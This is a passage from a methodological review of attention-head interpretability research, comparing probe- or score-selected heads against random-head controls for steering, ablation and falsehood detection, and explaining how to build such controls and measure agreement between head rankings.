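The extra flexibility is considerable. Sixteen random heads in a model of this size fall in about 13 different layers, and each of those layers needs its own vector $a$ with 4,096 entries. Setting the strength therefore takes about 53,000 trainable parameters, compared with 2,048 for the directions $b_h$. Selected heads that shared layers more often would have fewer strength parameters to train, which could put them at a small disadvantage.

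The edit can also use information from outside the chosen heads. Only the directions $b_h$ are restricted to those heads, while $a$ is applied to the outputs of every head in the layer. An edit at a random head can therefore depend on information from a high-scoring head in the same layer. The experiment shows that the edit can enter the running state at many different heads, but not that it would work without information from the other heads. Setting $a$ to zero outside the chosen heads would test that.

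Yin and colleagues trained constant offsets on preference pairs from the same benchmark, which helps show how much the flexibility matters. ITI's heads beat random heads by an average of 4.7 points, but random heads still achieved 22 of the 27 points that ITI's heads gained over the unedited models. Since a constant offset was enough for most of the improvement, input-dependent strength is probably not the main reason that random heads can work, though it may be the reason that they caught up completely.

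The comparison also depends on the metric. On multiple-choice questions, Wang and Veitch found that the probe-selected heads did slightly better than random ones even with trained edits, though their lead was smaller than with ITI's vectors. A multiple-choice score requires only that the model give the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and both probabilities can be so low that the model would never write either answer. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may have a special role in what the model "knows" even if they have none in what it generates, but they do not regard the small lead as firm evidence of this.

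Because Yin and colleagues scored TruthfulQA by multiple choice, this difference may explain part of LoFiT's advantage over random heads on that benchmark. It can't explain the advantage on MQuAKE, where the model had to produce the correct answer itself.

Finally, all the evidence comes from one model and one behaviour. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a successful edit proves localization. Hase and colleagues had already argued that a successful edit does not show that the location is necessary or the best place to edit, and Wang and Veitch extend this argument from MLP layers to attention heads. But one counterexample is weak support for the broader claim that random heads usually do as well.

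### Other comparisons with little or no gap

Results from detecting falsehoods point the same way, although they concern reading a model's outputs rather than steering it. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to every attention head and built detectors that average the predictions of one probe from each layer. They compared detectors that use each layer's best head, a random head (averaged over 50 draws), and the worst head. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance, in percent, that it rates a randomly chosen false statement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 50.

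| Model and dataset | Best heads | Random heads | Worst heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, HaluEval2 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 78.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, TrueFalse | 95.4 | 94.7 | 91.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, HELM | 88.3 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluEval2 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TrueFalse | 97.5 | 97.2 | 96.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HELM | 89.2 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HaluEval2 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 81.1 |
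| Qwen2.5-7B, TrueFalse | 97.4 | 97.1 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HELM | 88.4 | 88.0 | 87.9 |

Random heads were worse than the best heads in all nine cases, but never by more than 0.7 points. The ranking therefore carries some information, but hardly enough to matter in practice. Even the worst heads were at most 3.7 points behind the best.

The likely reason is that heads in the same layer are redundant. On HaluEval2, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 to 0.75, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues also computed an effective rank, which estimates how many independent signals a layer's heads carry, and found values between 3.5 and 5.7 in layers of 28 or 32 heads. Averaging over all the layers probably narrows the gap between random and selected heads further, since a poor head in one layer has little effect on the average. The result therefore does not show that one random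 head can replace the best head in the model.

Each random head in this experiment had its own probe, much as each random set in Wang and Veitch's second experiment had its own edit. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025), a study of robot control, likewise learns class averages for each chosen head, which then votes for a class according to how close its output is to those averages. Twenty random heads reached 82.5% accuracy, which the paper calls surprisingly competitive.

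*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) found little difference between selected and random heads in a vision-language model attacked with misleading words written in the image. It ablated selected heads to weaken the attack, and compared this with ablating the same number of random heads in each layer. On the easy and medium versions of the test, the two differed by at most 5 correct answers out of 3,166. On the hard version, ablating the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers, a lead of 0.9 percentage points. Ablating the selected heads improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, and each version had just one random draw, so the paper does not claim that its selection is superior.

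### Steering towards correct reasoning

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with 3 million parameters and 22 attention heads to play an arithmetic game. The model must combine six given numbers to reach a target, and it can backtrack from dead ends. The researchers could work out exactly which positions still allowed a solution, so they could label each step of the model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

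Probes could predict from the model's internal state whether its final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of its reasoning. The researchers then steered the model with the difference between average outputs on correct and incorrect reasoning. They chose heads either by the size of that difference or at random, and varied the number of heads. They tuned the steering strength on validation data separately for selected and random heads, which makes the comparison fairer to random heads than most. On 512 test problems, selected heads had no consistent advantage over random ones.

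But steering did not reliably help at any heads. In a related test on 256 problems, the best results for final answers were 5 corrected and 3 or 4 made wrong. Steering all 22 heads with probe directions corrected 3 answers and made 7 wrong. If no set of heads improves the model, even a good ranking cannot lead to an improvement. The model also has only 22 heads, so a random set of 11 would share 5.5 heads, on average, with any selected set of 11.

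*COMPASS* reports a more favourable result for selection in a model where steering did help. On the 500 mathematics problems mentioned above, accuracy was 45.0% with 8 selected heads steered, 41.1% with 8 random heads from the same layers steered, and 40.8% without steering. With 500 questions, the difference between two independent accuracies in this range has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so chance could account for the 3.9-point gap between selected and random heads. Using the same questions for both conditions should reduce that uncertainty somewhat.

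This comparison has the shared-data problem in a stronger form. *COMPASS* scores each head by how far the vector it would add there would shift the output towards tokens that tend to begin correct answers. The score is a sensible way to decide where to add a vector, but the random heads receive vectors with lower scores, so the comparison can't show whether those heads would have worked with better vectors.

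### What a null result leaves open

If random heads work as well as selected ones, the criterion is no better than chance at choosing heads, at least for that intervention, number of heads and measurement. Another criterion might still find better heads. In the single-head experiment, some heads clearly worked better than others, even though probe accuracy did not identify them.

Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that there is none. Wang and Veitch give a p-value for the comparison with ITI's vectors but not for the one with trained edits, where they say that random heads were "often" as good. Some random sets may therefore have been worse, and someone who picks heads at random gets one draw, not the best of 16. About 327 questions remained outside their training set. Even if they had tested on all of them, the difference between two independent scores near 90% would have a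 standard error of about 2.3 points. A gap of three or four points, about the size of LoFiT's average advantage, would therefore be hard to detect between one selected set and one random set. To argue that two sets are equivalent, researchers need to state the largest difference they would consider unimportant and show that their confidence interval excludes anything larger.

Heads are also hard to compare when scores are near either end of the scale. With trained edits, truthfulness and informativeness were already close to their maximum, so choosing better heads could raise them only slightly. At the other end, a model may do so badly on a task that ablating its heads can hardly lower its score. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found this floor effect on arithmetic in both GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, and recommends a continuous measure with scores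 away from both limits.

The size of the gap also seems to depend on how closely researchers fit the intervention to each set of heads. It was 16 to 25 points with V-Steer's fixed multipliers and 4 points on average with LoFiT's trained offsets, and it mostly disappeared with Wang and Veitch's more flexible edits. These studies used different models, tasks and numbers of heads, so the pattern is only suggestive. A direct test would train constant offsets at Wang and Veitch's 16 random sets and score them on both generated and multiple-choice answers. This would show whether random heads do as well because training gives them a good direction or because the edit's strength can vary with the input.

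## How to build a random-head comparison

The ranking is only one possible reason why selected heads beat random ones. The random heads may have come from worse layers, or the researchers may have drawn a single unlucky set. Each design choice in a random-head control rules out some of these alternatives but not others.

### Which heads to draw from

The pool that the random heads come from determines what the comparison tests. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) provides an example from audio language models, which take in sound as well as text. In each test recording, six people spoke in turn, and the model had to describe what one of them talked about. Das selected the 100 heads whose attention to the recording depended most on which speaker the question was about. To steer the model towards a chosen speaker, Das raised those heads' attention scores on that speaker's part of the recording and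 lowered them on the other five parts. A trial succeeded if the description matched the chosen speaker, so guessing would succeed one time in six.

In Ultravox, an audio model built on Llama-3.1-8B, 71 of the 100 heads also ranked in the top 100 when Das gave the underlying text model a written version of the task. Steering those 71 heads alone succeeded in 95.0% of trials. Das compared them with random sets of 71 heads from two pools:

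| Pool | Random sets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads outside the selected 100, with the same number in each layer | 5 | 15.0% to 40.8% |
| Heads inside the selected 100 | 3 | 84.2% to 97.5% |

The 71 heads stand out against the first pool but not against the second. The first comparison shows that the ranking selects heads that steer better than others in the same layers. The second tests whether it matters that the text model also uses these heads, and it provides no evidence that this matters. The second comparison is weak, though, because any 71 heads drawn from the selected 100 must include at least 42 of the 71 shared heads.

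To test a ranking, researchers should draw random sets from the same pool of heads that was ranked. If their search covered only the middle layers, the random sets should come from those layers too. Each random set should also be the same size as the selected set, because the number of heads can greatly affect the result. In Ultravox, the success rate was 28.3% with the top 25 heads, 69.2% with the top 50 and 98.3% with the top 100. These rates come from recordings that Das had also used to choose the heads.

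### Matching on layer, attention and output size

Even if the selected heads outperform heads drawn uniformly from the whole model, any heads in the same layers might have worked as well. A layer-matched control tests this by drawing as many random heads from each layer as the selected set contains. Because it keeps the layers fixed, it doesn't measure the criterion's ability to find good layers. The uniform control is therefore better for judging whether ranking heads is worthwhile, but a claim that particular heads matter needs the layer-matched control.

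A random set needs the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, because matching only the range of layers can give a very different baseline. The selected heads in Ultravox span layers 10 to 30. Two random sets of 100 heads from that range succeeded in 45.3% and 52.7% of trials, while ten sets that matched the exact number of heads in each layer averaged 25.0%. Either kind of random set can also be at the wrong depth for a different selection of heads. When Das ranked Ultravox's heads by a different score, the new top 100 had an average layer of about 6, so the existing layer-matched sets, which averaged about layer 23, could not serve as their baseline.

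Heads in the same layer still differ in what they attend to. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, examined this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. They ranked its heads by how much each attends to the part of an image that a question refers to. By varying the type of question, the image collection and the token positions where they read the attention, they obtained 12 rankings, and they kept the top 100 heads of each. They tested every set in two ways:

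- **Masking** stops the heads from attending to the image. The score is the drop in the correct answer's probability when the image shows that answer, minus the drop when it shows something else.
- **Steering** pushes the heads' attention towards one picture in a grid of four. The score is the correct answer's probability when the push is towards the correct picture, minus its probability when the push is towards a wrong one.

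Each ranking was compared with two groups of 20 random head sets. In the first group, each random head came from the same layer as the head it replaced. In the second, it also came from the same fifth of heads by image attention. The table shows how many of the 12 selected sets beat all 20 random sets in each group.

| Test | Layer-matched | Layer- and attention-matched |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 7 | 8 |
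| Steering | 0 | 4 |

The second control tests whether masking any heads with high image attention would have the same effect. All seven masking results held under this control, so high image attention alone does not seem to explain them. In a direct test, masking the 100 heads with the most image attention gave a score of −0.002, compared with 0.126 for the strongest selected set.

With steering, the selected heads looked better against the stricter control. Kadir and Sonntag don't treat this as a success for the rankings, because the average scores of the attention-matched controls ranged from −0.29 to 0.43 across the 12 rankings, and heads can beat a control with a negative score without steering well. A negative score means that steering towards the correct picture made the model less likely to choose it than steering towards a wrong one did.

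Attention matching also has limits. The selected sets attended to images three to six times as much as their layer-matched random sets. Attention-matched heads probably still attended to images less than the selected ones, because each band was wide, covering a fifth of the heads, and Kadir and Sonntag drew from the nearest band when one ran out of heads in a layer. The problem is worst when the matching variable is the selection criterion itself. As Das points out, once the 100 highest-scoring heads are selected, no heads with equal scores remain to draw.

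Output size matters for ablation, because removing a head that writes a long vector could disrupt the model whatever the head computes. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, took this into account when choosing a panel of eight heads in Qwen2.5-7B. The task is a form of copying. A prompt lists three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeats one of the letters, and the model should continue with the matching colour. Erramilli measured the margin by which the correct word's logit exceeds those of the other two, and built the panel in stages:

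1. Rank all 784 heads by how much more they attend to the correct word than to the other two.
2. Ablate each of the top 32 on a separate set of prompts, replacing its output with an average.
3. Keep the eight with the most reliable effects, with at most two per layer.
4. Pair each one with a control head and compare the two groups on 256 new prompts.

Each control head came from the same layer as its paired head, and from the same group of heads sharing one set of keys and values. Erramilli chose the controls by their attention pattern and output norm, without looking at the effects of ablating them. Ablating the selected panel lowered the margin by 3.454 logits, and ablating the control panel lowered it by 0.170.

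Testing on new prompts matters as much as the matching. Some heads at the top of any noisy ranking scored high by chance on the prompts used to rank them, so testing on the same prompts would favour the selected heads even if the ranking were worthless.

However, the control heads were not drawn at random. Erramilli looked for heads with little of the copying attention pattern, so the comparison has the same weakness as comparing the top and bottom of a ranking. There was also only one set of control heads, so the published 95% interval for the difference (3.053 to 3.520) reflects uncertainty from the choice of prompts but not from the choice of control heads. The gap was twentyfold, so other controls would probably not have changed the conclusion. Strict matching makes it hard to draw many alternative sets, because each group in this model has only seven heads.

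### Whether to exclude the selected heads

Random sets that can include selected heads, like the random halves in Shi and colleagues' experiments, understate the gap between selected and random heads. If a criterion selects K of a model's N heads, a random set of K heads includes K²/N of the selected ones on average, or about 10 when K is 100 and N is 1,024.

When the selected heads cluster in a few layers, a layer-matched random draw includes more of them on average than a uniform draw does. Huang selected five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, three of them in the first layer, which has only 12 heads. A uniform draw of five heads contains 0.17 selected heads on average, while a layer-matched draw would contain 0.92 if the selected heads were left in the pool. Huang therefore excluded them from the layer-matched draws but not from the uniform ones.

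Exclusion also widens the gap. With the selected heads in the pool, the comparison is with what someone would get by skipping the ranking altogether. Without them, it is with heads that the ranking rejected. If a set's effect is the average of its heads' effects, exclusion multiplies the expected gap by

$$\frac{1}{1 - K/N}$$

Excluding the selected heads from the random control increases the gap by about 11% when the selected set is a tenth of the model, and doubles it when the set is half of the model. At half, the control contains every unselected head, so it is the same as the complement arm and is no longer random. Researchers who select large sets should therefore report whether their control excludes the selected heads.

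### How many sets to draw

Suppose that researchers draw B random sets and find that k of them do at least as well as the selected set. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If the selected set were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places when we rank all the sets by performance. Its chance of placing in the top k + 1 would then be the fraction above. The added ones account for the selected set itself and keep p from reaching zero, which no finite number of draws could justify.

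With B random sets, p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), even if the selected set beats all of them. The table shows this minimum, the sampling error of p when its true value is 0.05, and the number of simultaneous tests that could still reach 0.05 after a standard correction.

| Random sets | Smallest possible p | Standard error near p = 0.05 | Tests that could pass after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
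| 1 | 0.5 | – | 0 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 50 |

Twenty random draws can support a claim about one set of heads, but only if the selected set beats all of them, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets and used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 20 draws per set, the lowest possible corrected p-value was 12/21, or 0.57. They therefore drew 250 random sets for the two rankings with the largest masking effects. Both selected sets beat all 250, and the corrected p-value was 12/251, or 0.048.

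The two selected sets scored 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the average of their random sets, a stronger result than that p-value suggests. The number of random draws limited how low the p-value could go, so it is worth also reporting the distance from the random sets.

Three random draws are not much better than one, because a set of heads no different from its controls would fall above or below all three half the time. Das notes that this happened in three of six comparisons, the number expected by chance.

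Averages also don't show how much random sets can differ. The table lists every layer-matched random set drawn from outside the 100 selected heads for two of the audio models. Each selected set in the table contains either those of the 100 heads that also ranked highly in a text model or the rest of the 100.

| Model and set size | Selected heads | Five random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ultravox, 29 heads | 38.3% | 0.8%, 15.8%, 32.5%, 38.3%, 65.0% |
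| Ultravox, 71 heads | 95.0% | 15.0%, 20.0%, 20.8%, 21.7%, 40.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio, 34 heads | 27.5% | 13.3%, 14.2%, 15.0%, 15.8%, 15.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio, 66 heads | 97.5% | 7.5%, 10.0%, 16.7%, 18.3%, 23.3% |

All five draws of 29 heads followed the same rules, yet their success rates ranged from 0.8% to 65.0%. A researcher who used only one draw could have reported that the selected heads led by as much as 37.5 points or trailed by as much as 26.7, depending on the draw. Das writes that one difference in the study did have the wrong sign until four more draws corrected it. For the sets of 66 and 71 heads, the selected heads were so far ahead that any of the draws would have led to the same conclusion.

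Steering scores in the visual study varied just as widely. Individual layer-matched sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1. Neither the heads' layers nor their attention to images explained the differences.

Das could not explain the spread either. It narrowed with larger sets in Ultravox but widened in Qwen2-Audio, so researchers can't assume that larger sets will reduce it. They also can't know in advance how many draws will be enough, and if each draw requires a training run, more than five may not be practical. Assuming that draws follow a normal distribution, the five sets of 34 heads in Qwen2-Audio imply that a sixth would fall between about 11% and 18%, well below the result for the selected heads. The same calculation for 29 heads in Ultravox gives a range wider than the whole scale from 0% to 100%, so no result for the selected heads could have stood out from the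 random sets.

### Why resampling the test items is not enough

Researchers often bootstrap the test items to put an error bar on the gap between selected and random heads. This treats the sets of heads as fixed, as in the test of LoFiT's borrowed heads, so the error bar can't show how much the gap might change with another random set.

To see the difference, let $a(S)$ be the true success rate when we steer with set $S$, and suppose that we measure it on $n$ independent trials. For a randomly drawn set, the variance of the measured rate $\hat{a}$ is

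$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{a}) = \mathrm{Var}_S\big[a(S)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[a(S)\,(1-a(S))\big]$$

The first term comes from the choice of heads and the second from the choice of test items. Bootstrapping the test items for a single random set of heads estimates only the second term.

In Ultravox, the total variance in success rate across the five 29-head sets is about 0.059. Each set had 120 trials, so the second term is about 0.0014, or 2% of the total. The trials came from 20 recordings with six target speakers each, so trials on the same recording may be correlated. Even if that correlation were perfect, the items would account for only about 14% of the variance. A bootstrap would therefore give a narrow interval around the success rate of whichever random set the researcher drew. Adding recordings would narrow the interval further without making the baseline more representative.

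The choice of test items can also add more uncertainty than the choice of random heads. In Qwen2-Audio, the success rates of the five 34-head sets differed by at most 2.5 points, or three trials out of 120, while the choice of trials alone gives each rate a standard error of about 3 points. A bootstrap that resamples both the random sets and the test items works in either case, if there are enough sets to resample.

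Das chose a simpler rule. The paper lists the individual draws behind its main comparisons, so readers can see how much the baseline varies, but it gives no interval for any difference between a fixed set of heads and a random control.

### Whether each set gets its own strength

Wang and Veitch trained a new edit for each random set of heads. In a simpler design, researchers can at least tune the edit's strength for each set. They usually choose the strength by trying several values on the selected heads, and the value that works best for those heads may not work best for random ones.

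Kadir and Sonntag show how much steering strength can matter. Their main steering tests used a strength of 10,000, the default in earlier work. They added this number to a head's attention scores on the target picture and subtracted it from the scores on the others. Because the softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, a number this large puts almost all of the head's attention on the target. At this strength, no selected set beat all of its layer-matched random sets.

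They also ran a small pilot at weaker settings, with 200 test items and five random sets for each of four selected sets. At a strength of 3, one selected set scored 0.869, while the best of its random sets scored 0.029. At a strength of 100, the same selected set scored 0.266 and the best random set 0.218. Two other selected sets also beat all their random sets at a strength of 3, and the fourth did not. Five draws can't give a p-value below 1/6, so the pilot is not firm evidence that the selected heads steer better. But it suggests that the null result at 10,000 is due as much to the strength as to the heads.

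The pilot used the same strength for every set at each step. A fairer test would use validation data to choose the best strength for each set, selected or random, from the same list, and then compare the sets on held-out data at those strengths. The Monte Carlo p-value remains usable because every set goes through the same procedure. Nwadike and colleagues came close to this by tuning the strength separately for selected and random heads.

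Testing seven strengths on each of 250 random sets to find each set's best one would take 1,750 validation runs. Plotting performance against strength for the selected set and a few dozen random ones takes fewer. If the selected set leads at every strength, the choice of a common strength can't explain its advantage. Comparing the sets at their own best strengths would still be a stricter test.

Ablation has no strength to tune, but the choice of replacement value can similarly change the results. When Erramilli replaced head outputs with zero instead of an average, the effect of the control panel tripled, from 0.170 to 0.528 logits, while that of the selected panel rose by only 18%. Setting an output to zero puts the model in a state that may never have occurred in training, so zeroing almost any head can do damage. In a study with smaller effects, this damage could hide a real difference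 or make unimportant heads look important.

### An audit of GPT-2 small

Huang combined several of these controls in one experiment on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In the main task, each prompt gives four words and then repeats the first three, and the model should produce the fourth. Huang generated 200 prompts, used half to choose heads, and held out the other half for testing. Huang scored each head by setting its output to zero and measuring the drop in the log-probability of the correct word, in nats (natural-log units).

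The audit began with a bug in existing code that was meant to remove one head at a time. The code set a slice of 64 numbers to zero after the output projection instead of before it. Each slice belongs to one head before the projection, but the projection mixes the heads, so the code removed a little of every head in the layer and no head completely. Huang compared the scores from this code with scores from a corrected version and found a correlation of 0.057, with no heads in common between the two top-five lists. The same comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, gave a correlation of 0.001 and again no shared heads.

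A random-head comparison might not have caught this mistake. Some parts of the running state probably matter more than others, so the top-ranked slices could beat random slices even though neither set corresponds to heads. Huang's code now tests that the edit sets the correct slice to zero and leaves all other inputs to the projection unchanged.

Huang also needed a measure that could detect the effect of a single head. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, so an ablation could make the correct word much less likely without changing the model's first choice. Its accuracy on the arithmetic questions, the comparison task, was already 0% and could not fall. The log-probability of the correct answer could still change on both tasks, from averages of −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 nats for arithmetic.

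Huang then compared the top five heads with 1,000 uniform and 1,000 layer-matched random draws. The table shows the average effect per head, in nats, on the held-out prompts, with the range containing the middle 90% of the random draws.

| Heads removed | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |

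No random draw had as large an effect as the selected heads in either model, so every p-value is 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 draws allow. An effect of 0.412 nats is substantial, as it would reduce the typical probability of the correct word from about 44% to 29%. In GPT-2 small, the selected heads' effect is 0.383 nats larger than that of random heads. The choice of layers accounts for only 0.022 nats of this, the difference between the layer-matched and uniform averages.

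These results don't show whether the heads matter for copying in particular. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where damage could disrupt almost anything the model computes later. To test this, Huang subtracted the heads' effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, which means removing the same heads also hurt arithmetic by about 0.273 nats, two-thirds as much as it hurt copying. The random sets averaged a difference of 0.011 nats, but about 77 of the 1,000 had a difference at least as large as that of the selected heads, giving p = 0.078.

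Huang committed in advance to reporting the result, then reran the experiment with 500 examples per task. The selected heads again beat both random controls (p = 0.001), but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), so the claim that the heads are specific to copying failed in GPT-2 small. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001), but Huang didn't repeat that experiment with more examples.

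The 1,000 draws were cheap because Huang never ran the model with a random set of heads removed. Huang had already removed each of the 144 heads separately, so the effect of a random set was simply the average of five of those results:

$$\bar{\Delta}(S) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{h \in S} \Delta_h$$

With this method, a million draws would need no more model runs than one. The experiment took about 200 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor. But it shows only that the selected heads matter more than random ones when removed one at a time. Single removals miss redundancy, so removing all five together could do much more damage than the separate results suggest. The same is true of any random set.

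Erramilli tested how far the combined effect of ablating several heads departs from the sum of their separate effects. Erramilli ablated every combination of the eight heads in Qwen2.5-7B and fitted two models to half of the results. The additive model summed the effects of separate heads, and the pairwise model also had a term for each pair. On the remaining combinations, the average error was 0.121 logits for the additive model and 0.040 for the pairwise model. Both are small next to the 3.454 logits for the whole panel, so addition works fairly well there. It works less well in GPT-2 small on a task that requires identifying who receives an object in a sentence. Earlier research on that task had found heads that take over when others fail. The additive model's average error there was 0.486 logits, which is large for the edits Erramilli was trying to choose, since their target effects were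 only 0.5 to 1.5 logits.

Averages of single-head effects are therefore a good way to screen a ranking, but supporting a claim about a set of heads requires ablating whole sets. This is practical when the intervention involves no training. Kadir and Sonntag masked 250 random sets of 100 heads for each of the two rankings they tested most closely, masking all 100 heads in a set at once.

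## How to measure agreement between two head rankings

Researchers have to compare two rankings of the same N heads to find out whether a criterion would select the same heads again from new data, or whether another criterion would select them too. A comparison with random heads can't show either. There are several standard measures of agreement, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of rankings.

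### Five measures of agreement

Spearman correlation compares each head's position in the two rankings. If $d_h$ is the difference between head $h$'s two ranks, and no heads have equal scores, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rho measures how well all the heads in a model keep their places from one ranking to the other. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho* that it is the natural measure of stability for anyone who combines several rankings by averaging each item's rank.

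Kendall's tau looks at pairs of heads instead. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

A tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs keep their order.

Both measures give the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top, but an intervention at 16 heads depends only on which heads come in the top 16. Jaccard overlap compares just the two top-K sets, $A$ and $B$. If they share $r$ heads,

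$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{r}{2K-r}$$

This measures how similar the two interventions' choices of heads would be. It ignores how far a head falls below the cutoff, so a head that drops from 16th place to 17th counts the same as one that drops to last.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, avoids a sharp cutoff. Let $A_d$ be the share of the top $d$ heads that the two rankings have in common. RBO averages this share over all depths, with weights that shrink as $d$ grows:

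$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values put more weight on the top ranks. The average depth under these weights is $1/(1-p)$, so setting $p = 1 - 1/K$ makes it equal to $K$, the number of heads of interest. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) similarly proposes RBO as an alternative to Kendall's tau because its classifier uses only the best-ranked patterns.

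Fleiss' kappa handles more than two rankings at once. It comes from studies of how well several raters agree, and here each ranking acts as a rater that sorts the heads into selected and unselected. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that this difference could take. For $M$ top-K sets, where a share $f_h$ of the sets include head $h$, it simplifies to

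$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\frac{M}{M-1}\sum_h f_h(1-f_h)}{K(1-K/N)}$$

Suppose a researcher ranks 1,024 heads on five samples of data and keeps the top 16 each time. If eight heads appear in all five sets and 40 others appear in only one set each, kappa is 0.49.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose a model has 20 heads and we select three. In the first example, the second ranking swaps the top three heads with the next three and leaves the rest in place. In the other example, the second ranking keeps the top three in place and reverses the order of the remaining 17. For RBO, we set $p$ to 2/3 and count agreement as complete beyond the last head.

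| Measure | Top three replaced | Top three kept, rest reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.96 | −0.23 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.91 | −0.43 |
| Jaccard overlap of the top three | 0 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Fleiss' kappa of the top three | −0.18 | 1 |

The contrast is greater in a larger model. With 1,024 heads, swapping the top 16 with the next 16 leaves a Spearman correlation of 0.99995, though an intervention on the top 16 would now act on entirely different heads. Keeping the top 16 in place and randomly shuffling the other 1,008 lowers the correlation to about 0.05, but the intervention would act on the same heads as before.

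A claim about intervening on K heads needs a measure of how much the top K heads of the two rankings overlap. Spearman correlation suits claims about the whole ranking, such as the claim that a score measures a stable property of every head.

It is also best to choose the measure before seeing the results. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) counted at least 15 measures of stability for feature selection, the task of choosing which input variables a predictive model should use, in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*. They warn that with so many measures available, researchers may be tempted to pick the one that makes their method look most stable.

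### How much overlap chance produces

If two sets of K heads are independent random draws from N heads, the number they share follows a hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(R=r) = \frac{\binom{K}{r}\binom{N-K}{K-r}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

The average overlap is $K^2/N$, which is 0.25 heads for two sets of 16 from 1,024. To test an observed overlap of $r$, we add the probabilities of $r$ and every larger value:

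| Heads shared, out of 16 | Probability of at least this many by chance | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.10 |

An overlap of two heads is already significant at the 5% level, even though the two sets differ in the other 14. The test can show that two rankings have something in common, but the size of the overlap measures how much.

Jaccard overlap also has a different chance level for each K. Two random halves of a model have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33, while two random sets of 16 from 1,024 heads average less than 0.01. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, showed this problem with ten random orderings of the features, where the average Jaccard overlap rose as the selected sets grew. Her alternative subtracts the overlap expected by chance:

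$$I_C = \frac{r - K^2/N}{K - K^2/N}$$

This index is close to 0 for random sets of any size and 1 for identical sets. If two sets of three features from a pool of ten have two features in common, the index is 0.52. When all sets have the same size, the average index over all pairs of sets equals the Fleiss' kappa above.

A chance correction treats heads as interchangeable labels, so it ignores whether some of them do the same job. If two rankings choose different heads with nearly identical outputs, every measure so far counts this as disagreement. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that account for such similarity. On all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, the only one of these measures without a chance correction behaved very differently from the rest. A measure that gives credit for similar heads therefore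 needs its own chance level.

### Rankings that only agree about layers

The hypergeometric test assumes that every head is equally likely to be selected. Real rankings often favour certain layers, and two rankings that favour the same layers will share heads even if their order within each layer is random.

Suppose that two criteria each select 16 heads from a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, and both take four heads from each of the same four layers. If they choose at random within those layers, the expected overlap is

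$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{K_\ell^A K_\ell^B}{n_\ell} = 4 \times \frac{4 \times 4}{32} = 2$$

where $K_\ell^A$ and $K_\ell^B$ are the numbers of heads that the two criteria select in layer $\ell$, and $n_\ell$ is the number of heads in that layer. The expected overlap is eight times the level for uniform draws. The chance of sharing at least two heads is about 63%, but the ordinary hypergeometric test would give such a result a p-value of 0.024.

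A layer-matched null corrects for this. We shuffle one set of scores among the heads within each layer, recompute the overlap, and repeat many times. The Monte Carlo p-value then shows whether the rankings agree about heads within layers. The same shuffling gives a baseline for Spearman correlation, which also rises when both rankings place heads from the same layers near the top.

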